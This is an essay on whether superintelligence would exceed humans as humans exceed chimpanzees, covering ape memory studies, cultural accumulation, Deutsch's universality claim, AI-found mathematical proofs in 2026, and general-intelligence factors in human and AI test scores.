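Russell and Vinding both cite memory as an ability in which chimpanzees surpass humans, even though humans are the more powerful species. The main evidence comes from Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, Ayumu and a group of students both scored about 80% at the longest exposure. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly for a person's eye to scan the screen, the students fell to 40% while Ayumu stayed at nearly 80%.

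But Ayumu had practised extensively, and the students hadn't. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice at the task, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* quotes a letter to *Science* in which the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson complained that people had repeated the claim "widely and uncritically" despite this basic error.

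The primatologist Frans de Waal argued in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* that people had caught up with Ayumu only on five numerals, while Ayumu could remember nine with 80% accuracy. A more recent study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, found that Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, touched four numerals in order at a steady pace of about 0.7 seconds, whereas people took 1 to 1.5 seconds, but these people were also novices. A fair test would give both species the same practice with nine numerals. Chimpanzees are impressively quick at this task, but it has not been shown that they have better working memories, and Russell's point about power doesn't depend on whether they do.

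### How knowledge accumulates

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who co-wrote the 2007 ape study, thinks human success depends as much on what people learn from one another as on individual brains. So do Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves. On their account, people copy one another closely enough to preserve a useful technique, language lets them teach it to those who never saw it in use, and cooperation gives them reasons to share it. Later generations improve the technique and pass on the improvements. After enough generations, an ordinary person can use tools and ideas that no one could have invented alone. Herrmann and colleagues even say that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

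A simple calculation shows how much copying could matter. Suppose each generation invents *n* new techniques and passes on a fraction *r* of those it already has. The total then settles at *n*/(1 − *r*). If each generation invents one technique, the group ends up with two techniques when it passes on half of the old ones, ten when it passes on 90%, and a hundred when it passes on 99%, even though the inventors are equally clever in each case. Old techniques also help people invent new ones, which this calculation leaves out and which would widen the differences further.

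Chimpanzees have local customs that they seem to learn from one another. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a long-running complaint that researchers demand proof of imitation or teaching before crediting apes with culture, but take it for granted in humans. It adds that most researchers of wild apes have no doubt that humans are the most cultural primates. The calculation suggests why a difference of degree in copying might look like a difference in kind after many generations.

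The timing of human progress is the best evidence that culture did much of the work. From the size of fossil skulls, *In the Light of Evolution* estimates that *Homo erectus* had about 62 billion neurons, and that *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals had 76 to 90 billion, within the range of people alive today. Our own species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and modern science a few centuries ago. A band of early humans had brains much like ours, and yet their power over other animals was closer to a chimpanzee's than to that of a modern state. So most of the gap in power that advocates of the chimpanzee comparison point to seems to have opened between humans with similar brains. (Skulls don't preserve wiring, so there could have been a late change in the brain that left no trace in its size.)

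The cultural account doesn't refute the first premise. A modest biological difference, such as in how faithfully we copy each other, may well have given us control of chimpanzees' future. But it would have done so slowly, through a process involving millions of people.

### Vinding's steps from zero to one

Vinding bases his objection to a second gap on this history. He counts both symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one. Language took us from no concepts of physics or biology to theories that explain most of what we see around us. Technology took us from using only the energy we digested to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and from no external memory to libraries.

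Vinding argues that later improvements can't compare with these steps. We can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve the predictions only slightly. People have already worked out the core of evolutionary biology, and that can happen only once. Machines could harvest far more energy and store far more information than we do, but he sees these as gains in quantity, like those humanity already makes every year. He also thinks our existing concepts would let us understand a good deal about any future mind.

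He grants that there is "a large grain of truth" in the claim that individual humans are simply more capable than chimpanzees, and he calls the human brain by far the most cultural brain of all. But he denies that the enormous difference we see today is mainly a difference between individual brains.

A first step can happen only once, but a difference can be just as large without starting from zero. If machines harvested a million times as much energy as we do, Vinding would have to call that a merely quantitative change, yet it could leave us with as little influence as gorillas have now. His examples from science also come from subjects in which people have been unusually successful, so they tell us little about subjects that still lack a good theory, where the first real understanding might be as big a step as Darwin's.

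Vinding says that the leap in understanding unfolded gradually from the first humans onwards and has accelerated in recent centuries. This also seems to conflict with the idea that the leap is a completed step, because the process is still speeding up.

### What culture needs from a brain

Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison can reply that a brain must be able to acquire culture to benefit from it. Chimpanzees have lived in human homes and laboratories with people eager to teach them, and some have learned to use numerals and respond to pointing, but none has learned physics. A human child in the same surroundings can learn it, so when the culture is the same, the difference between the brains is decisive.

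This is a fair way to measure the effect of brains with culture held constant, and Vinding could accept it. But early humans show that brains like ours achieve fairly little without our culture. Since both were necessary, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of our success came from each.

Individual intelligence and culture may also have evolved together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Under similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. This fits a version of the cultural hypothesis in which species with more chances to learn from others also evolve brains that are better at individual learning. If that happened to our ancestors too, a sharp contrast between individual intelligence and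 culture is misleading.

Another reply is that there may be further steps from zero to one that we can't name. No chimpanzee could have listed symbolic language among the abilities it lacked, so our failure to think of a further step is weak evidence that none exists. Bostrom's suggestion that there are talents no human brain supports has the same form. This reasoning counts against the claim that a second step is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one, and a mind that really had reached the last step could reason the same way. Herculano-Houzel's idea of critical points in the number of neurons does describe a way another step might happen, but she offers it only as a possibility and doesn't say where the next point would be.

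### A machine that starts with human culture

Humans differ from chimpanzees in both brains and accumulated knowledge. A machine trained on human writing would start with much of our knowledge, so any gap between it and us would have to come from what it did with that knowledge. The closest precedent is therefore a child and a chimpanzee raised in the same household, and the rival accounts disagree about whether we would resemble the child or the chimpanzee.

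If the number of processing units matters most, a larger machine should learn more than we do from the same library, as a child learns more than a chimpanzee raised in the same home. Developers should then see broad gains from enlarging a system without adding data, and possibly a sudden gain at some critical size. If the human advantage lies in particular mental machinery, as Yudkowsky has suggested, size would help only when training also happened to produce better machinery, so progress would be harder to predict from computing power.

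On the cultural account, a machine should quickly approach the limits of existing human knowledge and then slow down, because new knowledge has to come from experiments, practice and exchange with others. A single system working alone would be unlikely to outstrip a civilisation. Given Herrmann and colleagues' results, it is also uncertain whether a machine can add to human knowledge without social skills like those of children. Children need these skills to acquire their culture's knowledge, whereas a machine receives much of it through training.

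If culture made humans powerful, machines that carry culture better could become more powerful still, though as a population and over time. Each person absorbs only a tiny part of human culture, and a machine that absorbed most of it could combine ideas that no one person has ever known together. Machines can also copy what they have learned almost perfectly. In the calculation above, that puts *r* close to 1, where the total no longer settles at a low level and small improvements keep adding up.

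Vinding's argument leads to a similar forecast of continued growth, without a leap that puts machines in a different category from us. He infers that a sudden takeoff by one local system is unlikely. Anyone who expects a second step from zero to one should predict that the machine would reach results people could not learn even with a patient teacher and plenty of time, just as a chimpanzee living in a human household never learns physics. Results that are only surprising or new would fit all of these accounts.

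## Could a superintelligence have ideas that no human could understand?

If a superintelligence exceeded us as much as we exceed chimpanzees, we should be unable to understand some of its ideas however well it taught them, just as a chimpanzee raised among people can't understand physics. According to the universality claim, however, human minds can understand anything that any other mind can, given enough time and tools. For a long time, people could argue about this only from philosophy and the theory of computation. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems that had defeated mathematicians, so we can now also watch experts try to understand what machines have found.

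### Universal explainers

The best-known defender of the universality claim is David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, who calls people "universal explainers" in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument starts with computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any calculation that any other such machine could, given the right program and enough memory. Modern computers share this property, so a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, though it might need centuries to finish. A pocket calculator lacks the property because it can perform only a fixed list of operations.

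Deutsch thinks that people, like laptops, are universal computers. Any other mind is a physical system, so a universal computer could reproduce whatever it does. Such a mind's advantages over us would then be limited to speed and memory, and we can add to our own with paper, libraries and computers. We are also not confined to a fixed list of subjects, since we have explained things our ancestors never encountered, such as the insides of stars. Deutsch argues that believing in things we could never understand, even with this help, is much like believing in the supernatural. He also thinks that universality tends to arrive in a jump, as when a small improvement to a system of numerals suddenly lets people write any number. If our ancestors made such a jump and chimpanzees did not, there is no second jump left to make. Vinding's argument about steps from zero to one reaches much the same conclusion.

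The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding, because even a very simple system can be a universal computer. In a system called Rule 110, a row of black and white squares changes in steps, and the next colour of each square depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight cases to memorise. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a long enough row and the right starting pattern. A chimpanzee that learned the eight cases, and had endless paper and patience, would be a universal computer, but it wouldn't understand any physics it happened to be calculating. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese.

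The universality claim depends on Deutsch's other premise, that people can go on inventing explanations without limit. The evidence for this premise is our record of explaining things that evolution never prepared us for. That record is impressive, but it consists of successes, and it could look the same if there were also ideas we lacked without being able to notice.

The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Ramez Naam argue, more modestly, that we can reason abstractly about minds greater than our own, which a goldfish cannot do. Genewein and colleagues, for example, describe the far end of the range of machine intelligence, an ideal they call "Universal AI", as theoretically well understood. People therefore have a mathematical account of an intelligence far beyond their own, which is a good reason to reject the goldfish as a model of our position. It doesn't establish that we could follow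 such a mind's thoughts, because we can know what kind of thing something is without understanding its contents, as when people can say what a proof is but can't follow a difficult one.

### When memory and time run out

A universal computer can run any program only if it has unlimited memory and time, and nobody has either. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes a puzzle with a row of on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a particular position. The task is to count the settings that obey every rule. A child could understand the obvious method of trying every setting, but with 100 switches it works only in principle. There are about 10³⁰ settings, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years.

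Paper is also a poor substitute for some kinds of memory. It can store any number of symbols, but to see how several things relate to one another, a person has to hold them in mind together. The psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001) estimated that this working memory holds about four items. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of interacting variables, none of which could be understood separately. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

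People get around this limit on working memory by grouping many things into one. A mathematician thinks of "a prime number" as a single item and can use it to build further ideas, which also become single items. This works very well when a person can master the parts of a subject one at a time. It is less clear that it would work for an idea with twenty parts that all depend on one another. Bostrom expects quality superintelligence, but not the other forms, to solve problems of this kind. Working memory may therefore limit which ideas we can grasp, but nobody has shown that there are important truths about the world that can't be broken into smaller pieces.

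Some philosophers argue that more memory wouldn't help with certain questions. Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if none of its ways of forming concepts could let it grasp that thing. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and we can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that we can grasp everything. His candidate for something closed to us is the link between the brain and consciousness. We know consciousness by introspection, but we can't learn about neurons that way, and observing neurons never reveals consciousness. He concludes that neither method could give us the concept that connects them.

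Predictions that people will never know something have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and about 25 years later physicists were working it out from starlight. Still, McGinn's general argument doesn't depend on his example. Every other species we know of is unable to understand most of science, so Deutsch has to explain why humans are the exception, and an appeal to universal computers doesn't explain that.

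### In principle, in a lifetime, in time to act

Part of this disagreement is about the word "could". Deutsch's claim is about what humans could understand in principle, given any finite amount of time and help. A student would want to know whether they could understand something in a lifetime, and a chess player wants to understand a move before the clock runs out.

Whether people could understand a superintelligence's ideas depends on its form. People could learn a speed superintelligence's ideas afterwards, though often too late to act on them. A collective superintelligence might produce more in a month than anyone could read in a lifetime, even if each page were easy to understand. Only a superintelligence whose thinking differed from ours in quality, as ours differs from a chimpanzee's, would have ideas that a person could not learn even with a good teacher and decades of study.

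Failures to understand something quickly are therefore weak evidence for the chimpanzee comparison. They still matter, because people would have to make many decisions about a superintelligence's advice on its timetable. Mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians understand it as a community, with each specialist relying on others for most of the details.

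### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The most direct way to test the universality claim is to find an idea that a machine has and people lack, then try to teach it to them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with chess ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it had no human concepts to copy.

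Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. When the program analyzes a position, it explores many continuations and ranks some above others. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the higher-ranked lines with its activity along the lower-ranked ones, and treated each pattern that consistently distinguished the two as a possible concept.

The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts. They tested whether a concept was new by checking whether they could reconstruct its pattern better from AlphaZero's games than from games between top human players. They tested whether it was teachable by training a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it, and kept it only if that network then made choices more like AlphaZero's in positions it had not seen.

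In the last stage, four grandmasters first solved, without help, puzzles built around the concepts. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final puzzles than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

This is some evidence for the universality claim, because people picked up something of the ideas from a few examples, even though the system that produced them had not learned from humans. But four players is a tiny sample, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A player can also choose the right move without fully understanding the reason for it.

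The largest limitation is that the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker player could learn from examples. That was sensible if the aim was to teach chess, but it would have excluded any concept too complicated for a weaker player before the grandmasters saw it. The experiment therefore shows that some superhuman ideas in chess are learnable, but not what share of them are.

### How quickly people understood the exponential time proof

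The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test, because nobody selected the results for being easy to teach. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about puzzles like the one with the switches. It said, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of switches, as if a solver always had to try every combination of some fixed fraction of the switches. Hundreds of other results depended on the conjecture.

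In their note, dated the same month, Dias and Lima explain the main method in OpenAI's sixty-page paper to readers who know only school algebra. Suppose there are three switches. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The rules share switch 2, so we can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply.

The trick is to add a dial, *T*, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. When *T* is 0, the puzzle is the original one. When *T* is 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts, with three good settings for one and one for the other, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 in total. In between, the count is 5 − 2*T*, a straight line. Somebody who knows that the line passes through 3 when *T* is 1, and that its slope is −2, can follow it back to *T* = 0 to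 get the answer, 5. With many switches the line becomes a complicated curve, and finding enough facts about it with little computation takes a lot of work. But the idea is the same, and most people can follow it in a few minutes.

Experts soon worked out things about the proof that OpenAI had not told them. OpenAI's paper didn't say how large a puzzle has to be before the new method beats trying every setting. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, Dias and Lima found that the proof guarantees no improvement until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle far too large for anyone ever to write down. They also proved limits on how fast one version of the method could ever be. People usually can't derive results like these from an argument they have only checked line by line.

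Others worked out what was left of the field. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, note that a weaker replacement for the hypothesis was in circulation by 27 October, the day after the announcement. They proved that it is equivalent to a conjecture from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict, and that many of the old results survive on this basis with slightly weaker numbers. (They had some help from one of OpenAI's models with the writing and with checking details.)

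A proof can be clear and still give little idea of how to find the next one. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that he would much rather a human had found the refutation and could explain their thinking (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). He thinks the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution.

### The Riemann proof, from 17 million lines to six pages

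The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as code in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. By the next day two groups of Lean experts had confirmed it was correct.

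Hardly anyone could say how the proof worked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that "we just don't know what the proof is". Claude's description of the proof in ordinary language came to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge decided not to publish it.

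Alpöge didn't fully understand the proof himself. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he knew well. Claude then supplied some of the key steps, and Alpöge wrote that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof in this condition. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, and wrote that proving something and understanding it had become clearly different things.

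If the story had stopped there, it would look like good evidence for the chimpanzee comparison. But the proof shrank very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's code | 17.4 million lines |
| 25 November | Shortened code | 76,000 lines |
| 25 November | A more readable version of the shortened code | about 300,000 lines |
| By early December | Two expositions in ordinary mathematical language | 1,155 and 1,687 pages |
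| By early December | Michael Rubinstein's outline of the central argument | 15 steps |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's note on one part of the argument | 6 pages |

Most of these figures come from Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Luke Sernau of Anthropic shortened the code with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, found that the argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied for well over a century. One of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. The conflict between these two requirements yields the estimates that the proof needs.

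*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a note by the Berkeley mathematician Holtz, explains why the hypothesis follows from a particular inequality about primes, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Holtz takes a weighted running total over certain primes, samples it only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), and multiplies the value at *j*⁴ by 4*j*³. This multiplier is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the samples stand in for all the numbers between them. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, even one misplaced zero would make the resulting quantity swing too far upwards and break the inequality.

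Holtz leaves out the hardest part, the proof of the inequality, which readers still have to get from the Lean code. Her six pages therefore explain how the proof is organised but contain only a small part of it. ChatGPT helped her write them. AI also did much of the work on the two long expositions, and no one has yet reviewed either in full.

An optimist can point out that the original was hard to read for ordinary reasons. It was enormous and badly organised, and Alpöge himself said the code was full of garbage. No human could have read it in time to use it, yet within two weeks there was an outline in 15 steps. Chimpanzees don't make this kind of progress with physics. Something similar happened with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that an OpenAI model had proved in October. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says he has condensed that argument to half a page, according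 to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

A pessimist can reply that machines did a lot of the explaining, and that an outline can make people think they understand the whole when they don't. This worry is reasonable, and we don't yet know how many people will eventually be able to defend the hard inequality without consulting the code. But the universality claim allows us any tools we like, so help from a machine doesn't count against it.

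Researchers may also decide that a machine's explanation isn't worth the effort, which is very different from being unable to understand it. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI proof that settled one of their own open problems. The proof was superficially well written, but it offered little intuition, introduced a lot of new notation, and continued through complications where most people would have stopped to look for a simpler route. The researcher thought it would be easier to prove the result again than to work out what the AI had done.

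### New ideas, or old ones recombined?

Humans should be able to understand a proof that uses only familiar concepts, even if it is very long. A proof that needed a wholly new concept would be a better test of the universality claim, so a proof's value as a test depends a good deal on which concepts it uses.

The exponential time proof appears to combine mostly known tools in a new way. Dias and Lima trace its method of counting solutions with polynomials back to Leslie Valiant's 1979 work on matrices, and the step that reduces a puzzle to many simpler ones back to research from around 2000. The proof also uses error-correcting codes and a standard way of reconstructing a curve from its values and slopes. The same seems to be true of the quasi-Riemann proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it uses many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight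 or mental capacity to put together.

In some cases, the human work that an AI's proof builds on is easy to identify. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls at a certain rate as the number of copies grows. He left open whether it falls much faster, at an exponential rate. An OpenAI model has now proved that it does. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof begins where his paper stopped, then uses further techniques to get past the limits of his method.

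The Riemann proof is more puzzling. Keating's first impression was that it had "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. According to MeteoWeb, it adapts ideas from the Weil conjectures, a set of related problems that mathematicians solved in the twentieth century, and uses a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The length of the chain grows in proportion to the square root of the primes involved. This chain was reportedly Claude's decisive contribution. Theta lifts are not new, but nobody seems to have thought of using so many in this way.

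In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Rubinstein's outline suggests that the proof relies on such a connection. After the announcement, Tao said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and compared the method to strip-mining. James Maynard of Oxford thought it too early to judge how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique.

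The safest reading is that these proofs contain new combinations of ideas and at least one step that experts had not foreseen, but no concept that anyone has yet identified as wholly new. The same is true of most excellent human mathematics. A theorem may also turn out to be provable without any machine. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still examining a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, it will be very hard to argue that the theorem was beyond human minds.

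### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss what they call the "abstraction barrier", which might keep machines recombining human ideas indefinitely. On this hypothesis, a system that learns from human writing learns to think in human concepts and has no way to reach better ones. It might then be superhuman only in speed and memory. It would know every published result and search through combinations of them faster than any human team could.

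Their thought experiment is a model that learns only from texts written before Isaac Newton. Such a model could know everything that Galileo and Kepler wrote, and could compare all of it in seconds. The question is whether it would ever arrive at Newton's mechanics, in which the same force that pulls an apple to the ground also keeps the Moon in its orbit. Perhaps it would only produce ever more refined versions of the theories it had read. (It would be difficult to run the experiment properly, since far less text survives from before 1687 than developers use to train a modern model.)

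The results of 2026 don't refute the hypothesis, because a system confined to human concepts could still prove famous theorems that follow from known ideas in combinations too long or too unlikely for people to try. But they do show that such a system could achieve much more than the phrase "only in speed and memory" suggests. Many mathematicians had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis would require new theory. If Claude's proof turns out to contain some, a machine has already gone beyond human concepts in at least one field. Otherwise, human concepts were enough to solve a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years, and a machine limited to them may still have a great deal to discover.

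We should also expect the barrier to be weakest in mathematics, because a model can propose thousands of arguments and have software reject the bad ones, so it can learn from results as well as from human texts. AlphaZero learned chess from results, with no human examples. In physics, a better concept may not improve predictions for a long time. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits around the Sun, predicted less accurately than Ptolemy's older one. A system that learned only from immediate success would have kept Ptolemy's. We can therefore infer rather little from the proofs of 2026 about how the model with the pre-Newtonian library would do.

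The barrier and the universality claim are separate questions. If the barrier holds, machines will build their ideas from ours, and the main obstacles to understanding them will be their length and our lack of time. If it doesn't, machines may invent their own concepts, but those concepts need not be beyond our understanding. AlphaZero was never behind such a barrier, and grandmasters could still learn from it. Newton's concepts were new to everybody in 1687, and teenagers now learn them at school.

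The Riemann proof would support the chimpanzee comparison only if specialists still couldn't understand it after years of trying, even with the machines simplifying and teaching it as well as they could. In early December 2026 the proof was about two weeks old, and people were still making rapid progress in understanding it.

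## Is intelligence one quantity, and how much of it do humans span?

Both pictures of superintelligence place minds on a single scale. In the chimpanzee comparison, a superintelligence is about as far above humans as chimpanzees are below us. On the general-capacity view, people and machines have different amounts of the same capacity. Critics deny that such a scale exists. Those who accept it disagree about how much of it humans span, and so about how long AI would take to progress from the level of the least able human to that of the most able.

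### One factor in human test scores

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explained this. The pattern has held up across many populations and kinds of test, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. One factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores.

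The size of this factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the largest factor explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance. For ten tests, that is 10% if they are uncorrelated and 55% if *r* is 0.5. So the human figure means the tests correlate moderately well, and roughly half of the differences in people's scores come from more specific abilities and chance.

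Psychologists still disagree about what causes the pattern. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and others have looked for its basis in the brain's speed or in a particular network of brain regions. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no single cause is needed. If each test draws on a large sample of small, independent abilities, any two samples will overlap, and the scores will correlate. Abilities may also help one another develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more science. In either case, *g* would summarise the scores without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices.

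Even if *g* is a real capacity, it describes differences among people. An ability everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to the variance in scores, so studying that variance can't detect it. Nearly every child learns a language and no chimpanzee learns one as a child does, yet that difference would hardly show up in a study of human scores. Researchers have found a general factor in mice too, but this doesn't mean mice have a small amount of what we have. The human evidence supports a rough ranking of people, but it doesn't show whether chimpanzees or machines belong on the same scale.

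### A score for every possible mind

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the co-authors of DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure that would apply to any agent at all. It is a weighted average of how well the agent does across all the tasks a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments, each of which responds to what the agent does and gives it rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so a simple environment has a low K. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

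Suppose there were just three environments, with descriptions 1, 2 and 3 bits long and therefore weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. An agent that was perfect in the first and useless in the others would score 0.5. An agent that was useless in the first but perfect in the other two would score only 0.375. Any two agents can be ranked, however different they are, because each gets a single number.

The measure is continuous because the average can rise by very small amounts, and the formula has no step at the human level. Genewein and colleagues rely on this when they describe human-level AI and superintelligence loosely. They argue that, on a continuum, the large gap between the two matters more than exactly where each begins. They also note that an actual system can have very uneven abilities even though the measure is smooth.

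Nobody can compute the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given one. To be sure a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, including some that run for a very long time without stopping. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. AIXI, the ideal agent that would get the highest possible score, can't be computed either, and real machines can only approach its score.

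A more serious problem for the idea of a line is that a program's length depends on the programming language. If another language reversed the three lengths in the example, the first agent would score 0.125 and the second 0.75. There are therefore many Legg–Hutter lines, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing among them. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded for this reason that the measure is entirely subjective.

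### One factor in AI test scores

Researchers can also look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the tests. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken several of them, and models that do better on the harder benchmarks score higher.

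A single scale fits AI models' benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within the same category. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component captures about half the variance. A much smaller second component is higher for models that are good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which is the profile of Anthropic's Claude models.

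Other studies give anything from about half to more than nine tenths. Krakauer also reports the result of an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), which has by far the largest sample here:

| Who or what took the tests | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical studies | Many kinds | 40–60% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 benchmarks | About 66% |
| Models with at least 8 scores (Epoch AI) | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
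| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024 (Krakauer) | 4 benchmarks | 92% |
| 4 models since September 2024 (Krakauer) | 4 benchmarks | 64% |

The higher figures don't show that intelligence is more unified in machines than in people, because the samples mix old models with new ones. Similarly, in a sample of children aged 4 to 18, reading, arithmetic and even shoe size would all correlate, because all three increase with age. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task. The scores are also noisy. Nobody had established how far leaderboard rankings reflect real differences in ability, so Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the noise across more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography*.

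Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models began to specialise once developers trained some of them to reason at length. That is plausible, but the last group contains only four models. With so few, the largest factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and it will usually explain more. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm the change.

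Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. (The analysis predates the proofs of autumn 2026, which may weaken that example.)

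Under the general-capacity view, developers can add "more intelligence" only if we live in something like the deep world. In the contingent world, AI could still overtake humans at everything, but only if companies kept paying for each improvement.

### The case against a ladder

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, compares ranking minds along a single line with the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Biologists have given up ranking living species from lower to higher, because bacteria, cockroaches and humans have equally long histories of successful reproduction. Kelly thinks we shouldn't rank minds that way either. He asks how we would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and points out that squirrels can remember where they hid thousands of acorns.

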